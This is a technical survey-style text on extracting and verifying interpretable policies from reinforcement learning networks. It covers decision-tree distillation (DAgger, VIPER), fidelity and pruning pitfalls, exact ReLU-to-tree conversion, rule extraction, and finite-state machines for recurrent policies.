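For the linear CartPole rule, we can calculate by hand how far the inputs can shift before the action changes. The sum in the example state is 0.34. If every input shifts by ε in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by (1.0 + 1.7 + 19 + 3.5)ε = 25.2ε, so the action stays the same as long as ε is below about 0.0135. For a tree, a program computes the distance from the current state to the nearest state in each leaf with a different action, then takes the smallest distance.

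Bastani and colleagues did this for a tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) that plays Pong perfectly. The check took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. They also ran Reluplex, a leading solver at the time, on a network at the same five states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The comparison is rough because the tree was copied from a different network, and the ACAS Xu results suggest that current solvers would narrow the gap.

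Bastani and colleagues then verified whole games in a simplified version of Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle at the bottom. They assumed a minimum vertical speed for the ball, so a ball that starts in the upper half must return there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. If the solver can prove that the ball always returns, the same argument applies to the next 40 steps, and so on forever.

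The tree had 31 nodes and, like the network it copied, got a perfect return in testing, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a test at the top that chooses a safer action in these states. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. With either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

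The original network did not make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others. The proof covers only the repaired tree, which is a copy of the network, so it does not apply if the network plays instead.

Their CartPole results are more limited. In a version where the cart has to move right, a tree with a single test got a perfect return of 200, and the solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. The proof replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

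In another version, where the cart did not have to move right, they tried to prove that the policy is stable, meaning that it brings the cart and pole back to rest at the centre. Neither the network nor the tree was stable, although the tree's return was again perfect. The return depends only on keeping the pole up, so a policy can get a perfect return without bringing the cart to rest.

Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to copy a controller they had calculated from the equations of motion. This tree has one test, and each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a fixed action. To prove stability, they looked for a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest, as a pendulum's energy does when there is friction. Using a close approximation to the equations of motion, the solver took 3.9 seconds to find one that works whenever all four inputs start within 0.03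 of zero. They knew of only one method that would also work for a network, which is to check states one by one. It ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region 10¹⁵ times smaller.

The proof uses only the leaf that contains the upright position, where the tree is a linear policy. The tree's single test matters only because it marks where that policy stops applying.

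## Copying the network into a tree or a program

The trees that Bastani and colleagues verified began as copies of networks. Making such a copy, called distillation, doesn't require understanding the network's weights. A program runs the network (the teacher) on many states, records the action it chooses in each, and fits a simpler model (the student) to those records. Learning a tree by querying a network goes back to TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed for classifiers in the mid-1990s. When too few examples reached some part of the tree, TREPAN generated new inputs and used the network to label them.

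### Plain copying

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is to run the network for some episodes, record each state with the action the network chose, and train a tree or program to predict the action from the state. The usual tree-learning algorithm, CART, tries every input and threshold, keeps the test that best separates the actions, and repeats this within each branch. It never revises an earlier test, so its trees can be larger than necessary.

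*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes copying a MountainCar network with 1,419 parameters in this way, using 167,085 states from 1,500 episodes. Trees with seven or more levels of tests matched or slightly beat the network's average return of −154. The largest of them, with nine levels, had 570 parameters, about 40% as many as the network. In CartPole, three tests were enough to copy a network with 38,531 parameters and still get a perfect return.

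Plain copying fails when the student makes a mistake that the teacher never made. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger, gives two examples from video games. In the first, a linear policy learned to steer a kart around a track with no barriers by copying a human driver's laps. Training on more laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because good laps are all alike and none shows how to get back from the edge. In the second, the teacher was a planning program for Super Mario Bros. that always jumped well before an obstacle. The student sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because the training data had no example of getting out.

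The same can happen in CartPole. A network that keeps the pole within one degree of vertical provides no examples of a pole leaning eight degrees. A tree trained to copy it still gives an action for that state, but the action comes from a leaf fitted only to nearly vertical poles.

### DAgger

DAgger gets the missing examples by letting the student act:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
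2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the network would do in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new student to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a number of times, then keep the student that does best in fresh tests.

The kart drove one lap per round and stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The student was still a linear policy, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of training states.

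The paper also proves a limit on the loss of return. If the student picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that it reaches itself, and an episode lasts T steps, the expected loss is at most uεT. Here u is the most return that can be lost through one wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately. In the earlier example of 500 steps and one wrong action in 2,500, the limit is 0.2 points if u is 1. If a single wrong push can lose the whole episode, u is 500 and the limit is 100 points, the same as for plain copying. DAgger therefore helps most in tasks where the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes.

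### VIPER

DAgger counts every wrong action equally. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues used to make their trees, adds a step that concentrates on states where a wrong action is costly. It needs the teacher's action values. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from state s onwards if the policy takes action a now and the teacher makes every later decision. V(s) is the return to expect if the teacher makes the current decision too. The weight of a state is:

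weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

In a state where pushing left is worth 10 and pushing right is worth 9.9, the weight is 0.1. In a state where the two are worth 10 and 2, the weight is 8. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the pooled states in proportion to their weights, so it draws the second state 80 times as often as the first. CART then uses more of its tests on states like the second.

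The weight depends on the worst action, which may not be the one the tree chooses by mistake. For example, a state with action values of 10, 9.9 and 2 has a weight of 8 even if the tree only ever confuses the first two actions.

When a training method produces action probabilities but no action values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability instead. This gives a large weight to states where the network assigns an action a probability near zero. The weight measures the network's confidence, which can be high even when the choice of action hardly matters.

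| Task | Tests in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Simplified Pong | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| CartPole, moving right | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the highest possible. Bastani and colleagues also made Pong trees with DAgger alone, and these had to be much larger than VIPER's to reach the same score. A perfect score took 7,967 nodes (tests and leaves together) with DAgger and 769 with VIPER. A score of 20 took 3,459 nodes with DAgger and 127 with VIPER.

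Kohler and colleagues did not find this advantage. In their experiments, trees of the same size did about equally well on average with and without the weights. They suggest that the reason may be inaccurate action values from their teachers, their Pong trees' ability to test the difference between two inputs, or the way they limited the trees' size. They capped the number of leaves, while Bastani and colleagues capped the depth. Under a depth cap, CART can keep adding tests to every branch, even where they hardly help, so some of DAgger's extra nodes may have been unnecessary. The weights are easy to try if the teacher has action values, but they don't reliably make trees ten times smaller.

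### Choosing the student and its inputs

Networks are most often copied into trees. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied game-playing networks into decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions. Trees generally did best, and linear regression did worst in most settings. One likely reason for its weakness is that it treats an action's number as a quantity. In MsPacman, which has nine actions, it may output action 5 for a state that resembles some examples of action 2 and some of action 8, even though action 5 could be an unrelated move. Logistic regression avoids this because it scores each action separately.

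A student can also be a short program, a set of logical rules or an equation. Kohler and colleagues turn their trees into Python programs made of if-else statements. For Pong, they asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate these programs against three alternatives, including logical rules and polynomial equations, and the Python programs got the highest ratings. Such ratings don't measure how well people could predict the policy's actions.

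A stricter size limit makes the copy easier to read but can make it perform worse. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) limit the trees in *MAVIPER* to six levels of tests, or at most 64 leaves, to keep them readable. Kohler and colleagues found that programs with 64 nodes matched the networks on six of eight Atari games, but none could match them at Tennis or control a simulated walking robot.

The number of rounds varies widely. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games for Pong, and Kohler and colleagues usually ran ten rounds of 10,000 steps. Both kept the best tree across all rounds. The best of 80 trees probably scored well partly by luck, so measuring its return again on new episodes is safer.

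The student doesn't need the same inputs as the teacher. The Pong network that Bastani and colleagues copied takes images as input, while their tree uses the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. This makes the tree much easier to read, but it can't be used to explain how the network gets from pixels to a decision. Kohler and colleagues remove inputs that never change, which cuts the number of inputs for the game Seaquest from 172 to 54.

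Even a tiny tree can be useless as an explanation if readers can't interpret its inputs. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted trees to 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the MsPacman screen. One of these trees first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Anyone can carry out this test, but they can't tell from it how the policy responds to ghosts or walls.

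### When a close copy plays badly

Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which a student that imitates its teacher more closely can earn a smaller reward. In a version with 100 steps, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A turning just before the left end leads to a reward of 300, and the right end has a reward of 299.5. The teacher goes left and takes the turning. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in 99 of the 100 states it passes through but misses the turning and gets nothing, while a student that always goes right disagrees in 99 of 100 states and gets 299.5.

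*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) gives an example with four states arranged in a two-by-two grid. The agent earns a reward for every step it spends in the bottom right square, which it cannot leave once it arrives. A tree with one test can solve this task by sending the agent right in the left column and down in the right column.

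The teacher's action in the goal square makes no difference to its return, so the choice depends on how its program breaks ties. Suppose it goes left there. It now uses three different actions, but a tree with one test has only two leaves. If an episode starts in the top left square and lasts ten steps, the teacher goes right, then down, then left eight times. We can compare two trees on these ten steps:

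| Action in left column | Action in right column | Agreement with teacher | Result from top left |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | down | 2 of 10 | reaches the goal |
| right | left | 9 of 10 | goes back and forth forever |

The tree that best imitates the teacher never reaches the goal. With exact action values, VIPER would give the goal square a weight of zero, because all actions there are equally good. But the experiment used learned values, and both DAgger and VIPER still found the best tree less often when the teacher broke ties by the order of the actions than when it broke them at random. With random tie-breaking, VIPER almost always found it.

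Fidelity should also be compared with a baseline. One of the MsPacman networks that Qian and colleagues studied chose the same action throughout the recorded games, so a tree with no tests would match it perfectly. Similarly, if a network pushes left in 90% of states, a copy with 90% fidelity may simply push left every time.

Some fidelity figures also rely on a loose definition of agreement. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a network that switches connections in a power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. They report 99.9% agreement when the network's action only has to be among the tree's top three choices. But the tree can take only one action at a time, and its first choice matched the network's in 78.3% of states.

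### Teachers that are hard to copy

One network can be much harder to copy than another with the same return. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained two networks for each of three tasks. They measured robustness by adding random noise to a network's action values until its return dropped. Then they copied each network into trees with a linear formula at each leaf. These trees predict the action values, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction.

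Both CartPole networks had a perfect return of 500. Trees copied from the more robust network scored between 54 and 75, depending on the pruning method, and trees copied from the other scored between 15 and 19. Random actions scored 21. In MountainCar, trees copied from the less robust network never reached the flag, while the others averaged about −154, close to the −141 of the network they were copied from. Results in Acrobot, the third task, were mixed. With only two networks per task, the effect of robustness can't be separated from other differences between the networks, but the results show that a network's return is a poor predictor of how well its copies will perform.

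Trees with smaller prediction errors sometimes played worse. After pruning, the CartPole trees copied from the less robust network had a typical error of about 1.2 in their predicted values, compared with about 1.4 for the others, yet they played far worse. Small errors matter when the actions have similar values. If left is worth 99.0 and right is worth 98.5, an error of 1 can reverse the choice.

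Green and Sheppard suspect that the trees reached states in which the less robust network had never learned what to do. This problem limits DAgger too, because looking up the teacher's action in an unfamiliar state helps only if that action is good. An engineer can check for this problem by starting the network in states the copy reached and seeing whether the network recovers.

### The same actions for different reasons

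Even perfect agreement doesn't show that a copy works the same way as the original. Kohler and colleagues copied a hand-written rule for fertilising maize, so the copy can be compared directly with the rule. The rule applies 27 units of nitrogen 39 days after planting, 35 units after 45 days and 54 units after 80 days. The program they extracted has five tests and chose the same amount as the rule every time.

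One of the program's tests is whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5. The numbers fit if "nitrogen" means the total applied so far. That total is 27 on day 45 and 62 on day 80. The difference happens to be −18 on both days, so the program uses one test for both. If someone applied 30 units the first time, the original rule would still give the second dose on day 45, but the program would wait until day 48.

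An agronomist confirmed that the inputs the program uses make sense, since a plant's nitrogen needs depend on its growth stage. That may well be why the experts chose those dates, but the rule uses only the number of days. A copy can match its teacher perfectly and seem reasonable to an expert while misrepresenting the basis of the teacher's decisions.

Correlated inputs cause the same problem in copies of networks. In Pong, the opponent's height on the screen has a 99.9% correlation with the ball's. One of the six tests in Kohler and colleagues' program for Pong uses the opponent's height, but CART could have picked either input with almost the same result. This test alone therefore doesn't show that the network uses the opponent's height. Running the network itself with the two inputs separated can show whether it does, for example in a version of the game where the opponent stands still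 after returning the ball. Many policies get worse in that version.

When two copies fitted to different episodes have similar fidelity but use different inputs, at most one of them correctly shows which inputs the network relies on.

### Trees that are too large, and pruning

A copy can also have a good return but still be too large to read, which leaves it useful mainly as input to a solver. The half-cheetah tree in the VIPER experiments has 4,878 tests. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 to 4,200 tests for each agent. The largest of these contain about 8,400 numbers, at two per test, compared with 4,610 parameters in the CartPole network.

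Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, studied how far such trees can shrink. They first copied networks for ten tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. These are six of the results:

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander with continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
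| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The first LunarLander tree did much better than the network it was trained to copy. That helps if the tree will be used to land the spacecraft, but it also means the tree lacks whatever fault holds the network back, so an engineer can't find that fault by studying the tree.

Their pruning method runs the tree, counts how often each node is used and removes a batch of the least-used ones. If the return falls too far, it restores the batch and tries removing each half separately. It also removes any test whose two leaves give the same action, since this never changes a decision. In most tasks, the method did better than two simpler ones that don't check the return during pruning.

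In CartPole, one of the last steps reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its return. For LunarLander with continuous actions, the results at various sizes were as follows:

| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the original tree's return with 3% of its leaves. The return had fallen to 137.9 at 116 leaves before rising again, so stopping there would have left a larger and worse tree than the 32-leaf one. The spread is so wide that small differences between rows may be chance, and anyone who picks the best row should test that tree again.

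Pruning by use is especially risky in control tasks because a rarely used leaf may be the one that saves the pole when it is about to fall. The check on the return protects this leaf only if the test episodes include such a situation.

The method also accepts any change that maintains the return, even one that makes the tree a less accurate description of the network. Someone who wants to explain the network should measure fidelity again after pruning, or use fidelity to decide which changes to accept.

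### Measuring a copy

*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes judging a copy by its return, its agreement with the network, its number of parameters, and the distance between its value function and the network's. To get this distance, we start the network and the copy from the same set of states, compare their returns from each state, and combine the differences into an average. A copy that chooses different actions but gets the same return from every state has a distance of zero.

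On MountainCar, agreement predicted a copy's return better than this distance did. The researchers also tried trees with probabilistic tests, and on CartPole neither measure was clearly related to the return of these trees. A likely reason is that they calculated both measures on an even grid of states, many of which a good policy never reaches.

The paper also cites a 1995 survey of rule extraction that includes another useful criterion, consistency. Extracted rules are consistent if they stay the same when the network is trained again.

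Agreement needs a different definition when actions are continuous, as with the torque of a motor. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses both the squared difference and the correlation between the copy's torque and the network's. Correlation alone would not be enough, since it would be perfect even if the copy always applied half the network's torque. The paper separately reports the share of episodes in which the copy keeps its balance for 1,000 steps.

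For a small policy network, a reasonable report on a copy would include:

- its agreement with the network on the states the network visits and, separately, on the states the copy visits, next to the score for always choosing the most common action
- its agreement on the states with the largest VIPER weights, where mistakes cost most
- both policies' returns from the same starting states, including unusual ones
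- its number of tests and leaves, and whether a second copy uses the same inputs

A large gap between the two figures in the first item suggests that the copy drifts into states it has not learned.

### Explaining the network or replacing it

If the network stays in control, a copy is evidence only that the network usually does what the copy predicts in states like the tested ones. A pilot who uses a tree with 95% fidelity to predict the network's next action will be wrong about one time in 20. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of predicting 20 actions in a row correctly is about 36%.

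A copy doesn't show which inputs the network relies on, or what the network would do in states unlike the tested ones. It can suggest answers, but an engineer has to check them by running the network on changed inputs. As with the repaired Pong tree, a proof about the copy doesn't apply to the network.

If the copy replaces the network, fidelity no longer matters. Milani and colleagues judge their trees only by task performance, because they intend to deploy them. The copy needs its own safety tests, since the network's good record doesn't apply to it. If several agents work as a team, their copies also need to be tested together. A tree that works well alongside three networks may do badly alongside three other trees, so MAVIPER has all the trees act together when it collects training states.

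In the CartPole experiments by Kohler, Akrour and Preux, small trees copied from networks did better than trees trained directly on the task. The network is used only to train the tree, so it would be unnecessary if a tree trained directly did as well.

An engineer can also correct a deployed copy by hand. In Seaquest, the player's submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the training reward gives no points for bringing them to the surface. Neither the network nor its copy learned to do it. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the copied program to send the submarine up, and the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

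## Extracting rules from the network's own units

Unlike distillation, rule extraction uses the network's weights and hidden units as well as its actions. For a ReLU network, this can produce rules that choose the same action as the network in every state, including those that no test episode has reached. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) traces rule extraction to the late 1980s, but the early methods only approximated the network.

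### An exact conversion by hand

Take an invented policy with two inputs, x and v, and two hidden units:

score = 0.5 + 2·ReLU(v) − 3·ReLU(x + v − 1)

The policy pushes right if the score is above zero and left otherwise. Each unit is either on or off, which gives four patterns. Within each pattern (a linear region), the score is a plain weighted sum:

| v | x + v | Score | Pushes right |
|---|---|---|---|
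| at most 0 | at most 1 | 0.5 | always |
| at most 0 | above 1 | 3.5 − 3x − 3v | if x + v is below 7/6 |
| above 0 | at most 1 | 0.5 + 2v | always |
| above 0 | above 1 | 3.5 − 3x − v | if 3x + v is below 3.5 |

The policy can push left only when x + v is above 1, but the final rule doesn't need to mention this because its other conditions already guarantee it. If x + v is at least 7/6, it is above 1. If v is above 0 and x + v is at most 1, then x is below 1, so 3x + v is below 3 and can't reach 3.5. The whole network therefore reduces to one rule, which is to push right unless either v is at most 0 and x + v is at least 7/6, or v is above 0 and 3x + v is at least 3.5.

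For x = 1.1 and v = 0.3, the network's score is 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.1, so it pushes left. The rule gives the same action, since 3x + v is 3.6. On a chart of x and v, the border between pushing left and pushing right is a single line that bends at x = 7/6, v = 0. What-if answers read from this chart are also correct for the network.

### ReLU networks as oblique trees

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, describe a program that does this conversion for any fully connected ReLU network:

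1. Make the first hidden unit the top test of a tree, asking whether its sum is above zero.
2. On the "yes" branch, keep the unit's weighted sum. On the "no" branch, replace it with zero.
3. Repeat this on every branch for each remaining unit. For units in later layers, substitute the formulas from the layer before, so that every test is a weighted sum of the original inputs.
4. At the bottom of each branch, work out the output. If the actions are continuous, each leaf holds a weighted sum. If the policy chooses between actions, further tests compare their scores.

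They prove that the resulting oblique tree gives the same output as the network for every input. The tree has one level per hidden unit, so a ReLU version of the CartPole network would need 128 levels, plus one to compare the two scores. A single decision would take 129 tests with four multiplications each, or 516 multiplications, compared with the network's 4,480. But the tree might have to cover up to 2¹²⁸ patterns of on and off units, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Most of these are impossible, though the limit we worked out earlier is still about 460 billion. Every test would also use a weighted sum of all four inputs, which makes even one path hard to read.

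Removing branches that no state can reach helps computers more than people. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds and leaves out these branches as it builds the tree. For a fixed number of inputs, actions and layers, the tree's size then grows only polynomially with layer width. Each of the paper's MountainCar and CartPole networks took under a minute to convert. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network on MountainCar, and up to twice as fast on CartPole. The tree and the network always choose the same action, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network, unlike Bastani and colleagues' proofs about trees trained to imitate a network.

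Even with this speed-up, verifying many steps at once remained slow. For a MountainCar network with a single hidden unit, whose tree has three leaves, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds to verify more than 38 steps with the network or more than 64 with the tree.

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent method that builds only the branches that match patterns in the training data, and can add more when new patterns turn up. They acknowledge that the trees may still be too complex to understand, so they use them mainly to calculate how much each input matters.

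### Training networks small enough to convert

Orfanos and Lelis get short programs by training very small networks. A network with six hidden units becomes a tree with six levels and at most 64 leaves. They also trained networks with 32 units and pruned every branch that the policy did not use in test runs.

Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, a master's thesis, reports the same comparison with more runs. Its strongest rival is π-PRL, a method that trains an oblique tree directly by replacing its hard tests with smooth ones. These are the average returns, with the number of patterns that the 32-unit networks used:

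| Task | VIPER, 6 levels | π-PRL, 6 levels | Converted, 6 units | Converted and pruned, 32 units | Patterns used (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −5.1 | −4.9 | −4.0 | 510 |
| Walker2d | 711 | 5,178 | 4,829 | 5,339 | 720 |
| Hopper | 619 | 3,535 | 3,642 | 3,300 | 780 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,764 | 10,773 | 7,317 | 10,308 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 2,080 | 5,680 | 3,505 | 5,393 | 1,600 |
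| Swimmer | 335 | 340 | 366 | 341 | 240 |
| BipedalWalker | 204 | 274 | 294 | 285 | 6,200 |
| Pendulum | −196 | −145 | −138 | −135 | 340 |

The six-unit programs beat π-PRL on five of the eight tasks but fall well behind on half-cheetah and ant. The 32-unit programs nearly match π-PRL on those two tasks, but they have thousands of leaves, each with a separate weighted sum for every joint. The case for longer programs is also weaker in the thesis than in the paper. In the paper, which averages five runs of the conversion method, the 32-unit programs beat π-PRL on six tasks. Over the thesis's ten runs, they beat it on five, and the difference on Swimmer is less than a point.

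The pruned trees are no longer exact everywhere, since they have no branch for a pattern that never came up in testing.

At the other extreme is a network with one hidden unit, trained on a version of MountainCar where the push can be any number from −1 to 1. With position p and velocity v, its exact program is:

- if −2.2 − 3.8p + 114.3v ≤ 0: push −6.1
- otherwise: push −102.3 − 169.8p + 5,116.5v

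The task cuts off any push outside the allowed range, so −6.1 is a full push left. Orfanos simplifies the program by hand to "push the way the car is moving", reasoning that the velocity terms dominate. The average return drops only from 92.8 to 92.2, but the two programs sometimes push in different directions. If the car is climbing the right-hand slope at p = 0.3 and v = 0.02, the test in the exact program comes to −1.05, so it pushes left, while the simplified program pushes right.

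Orfanos also combined conversion with copying in a method called AugTree. An ordinary tree learner copies the network but can use the sums computed by the network's first-layer units as extra inputs. On LunarLander, AugTree's trees solved the task with two levels and matched the network with three, while VIPER's trees, which test one input at a time, needed eight and ten.

One simplified AugTree policy has three tests, and two of them are easy to follow. One fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast for its height, and the other turns the engines off once a leg touches the ground. The top test is harder to follow because it weighs all eight inputs. Orfanos can only suggest that it perhaps checks the craft's horizontal position, which has the smallest of the eight weights. Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that they assumed their programs were interpretable and did not test this.

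### Layer-by-layer approximation

Other methods give up exactness and use only tests on single inputs. DeepRED starts at the last hidden layer and fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's units. This gives rules such as "if unit 3 is above 0.2 and unit 7 is at most 0.5, the answer is A". It then replaces each condition with rules about the layer below, and continues down to the inputs. The number of rules can grow very quickly. If ten rules describe the condition on unit 3 and ten describe the condition on unit 7, DeepRED has to combine them into 100.

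Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this multiplication with ECLAIRE. It also fits rules to each hidden layer, but then trains one tree per rule to predict directly from the inputs whether the rule's whole condition holds. In the example, this might give ten rules instead of 100. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers and takes a majority vote of those that apply.

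They compared ECLAIRE with a DeepRED variant that uses a newer tree learner, and with plain copying of the network's outputs. Each cell gives the average number of rules and the fidelity:

| Task | Outputs only | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial data) | 1; 53.0% | 9,150; 88.1% | 87; 91.4% |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical subtype | 22; 93.0% | 4,141; 92.3% | 48; 94.7% |
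| Breast cancer, histological subtype | 13; 89.3% | 599; 89.3% | 30; 89.4% |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 58; 85.4% | 5,143; 81.0% | 396; 87.4% |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 151; 94.1% | 263; 86.4% | 1,485; 94.6% |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 468; 60.3% | 16,203; 4.1% | 1,219; 55.7% |

The hidden units made a big difference only on XOR, where the answer depends on whether two of the ten inputs are on opposite sides of 0.5. Testing either input alone doesn't help predict the answer, so an ordinary tree learner stops splitting immediately. The network's hidden units already combine the two inputs, so ECLAIRE can build rules from them. Still, it uses 87 rules for a task that four rules describe perfectly.

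On the next four tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity is at most two percentage points higher than plain copying's, and it uses two to ten times as many rules. On letter recognition it does worse, although adding the original inputs as another layer raised its fidelity to 64.7%. The voting also makes ECLAIRE's rules harder to use, because someone who finds a rule that fits a case still has to check how all the others vote. All six tasks are classification, so the figures don't measure how well a policy made of such rules would handle situations caused by its own mistakes.

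A less ambitious approach is to describe one unit at a time. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a logical formula for each hidden unit. In a LunarLander network, one unit matches the formula "left leg and right leg both touch the ground" with an overlap of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula describes what the unit detects, but the unit's effect on the engines depends on the rest of the network.

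Engineers can also design a network to make its rules easier to extract. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes networks in which a unit can act as a logical operation. If every unit meets a certain condition after training, the network is exactly equivalent to a logical formula.

### Rules that allow for ties

When two actions are equally good, a network may choose between them arbitrarily, and we saw earlier that copying such choices can mislead a small tree. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) use rules that allow either action. Their method uses only the network's action probabilities, not its hidden units, so strictly speaking it is distillation.

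Coppens and colleagues count an action as acceptable if its probability is at least 90% of the most likely action's. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, the cutoff is 0.405, so the first two actions are acceptable. An established algorithm called CN2 then searches for one rule at a time. It scores each rule by multiplying the share of examples the rule covers by how much more often its action is right for those examples than for examples in general. Coppens and colleagues changed the score so that any acceptable action counts as right.

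The test was a 20-by-20 grid where the agent has to reach the top right corner and avoid some mud near the middle. In most squares, going up and going right are equally good. The ordinary algorithm has to pick one at random for each example, so the examples form a patchwork of the two actions and it needs rules for several separate areas. The new version needs two rules: go right until the edge, then go up. These rules ignore the mud. A second stage compares the rules with the network during play and refines any rule whose action differs from the network's, which gives seven rules and optimal behaviour.

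In a Mario game, the first stage produced ten rules, seven of which have "jump" as their action. These rules are easy to read but perform badly, because Mario also has to move right to finish the level. The refined rules achieved about the same return as the network, but they are harder to read. One rule for moving right has seven conditions, four of which require something to be absent from a particular square.

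The 90% cutoff makes sense only if actions with similar probabilities are similarly good. Coppens and colleagues chose a training algorithm for which this is roughly true, but it may not be true for other policies.

Rules can also reveal faults in a network. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) extracts rules that cover part of a policy's behaviour, generalises them to related situations and enforces them while the policy runs. If the return goes up, the policy was making a good decision in some situations but failing to make it in similar ones.

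### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy's action can depend on everything it has observed so far. Converting the policy exactly into a tree is even less practical, because the tree needs a new set of levels for every time step. Researchers instead look for a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of memory states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation.

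In principle, every recurrent policy is already a finite-state machine, because computer arithmetic has finite precision (*Differentiable Exact Learning*, 2026). But a memory of 32 units with 32 bits each has up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states, so the task is to find a much smaller machine that behaves nearly the same.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this in five steps:

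1. Run the policy and record its memory and its processed observations.
2. Train two small networks to compress these records and reconstruct them. The units in the middle can only be −1, 0 or 1, so each record becomes a code.
3. Insert both networks into the policy. If the return drops, train the combined network to match the original action probabilities.
4. Run the new policy and list every code that occurs and every change from one memory code to another.
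5. Merge states that lead to the same actions whatever comes next, and merge observations that always have the same effect.

They applied the method to policies for six Atari games. For each game, the table shows the machine with the highest score, or the smallest one in a tie:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging | Observations after merging |
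|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

Some of the machines show surprisingly simple policies. In Pong, each observation leads to the same action whatever state the machine is in, so the policy doesn't use its memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one observation, so their actions don't depend on what is on the screen. The Freeway policy always goes up, and the Bowling policy plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions. Koul and colleagues note that the Bowling pattern is not obvious from watching the game.

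The Breakout machine lost almost half the score because it never presses the fire button, which the player has to do to continue after clearing the first board. The reconstruction was poor in such rare states.

A small machine can also be hard to interpret. The Pong table is small, but its ten observations are codes computed by a neural network, and Koul and colleagues had not yet worked out what the codes mean.

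Later work connects these machines to verification. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts them in two ways. One applies an existing algorithm to recorded observations and actions, so it uses outputs only. The other trains the recurrent network with an encoding of its hidden states. *Differentiable Exact Learning* groups similar hidden states, or gradually pushes the network towards definite transitions during training. Its proofs cover the extracted machine and apply to the network only under additional conditions.

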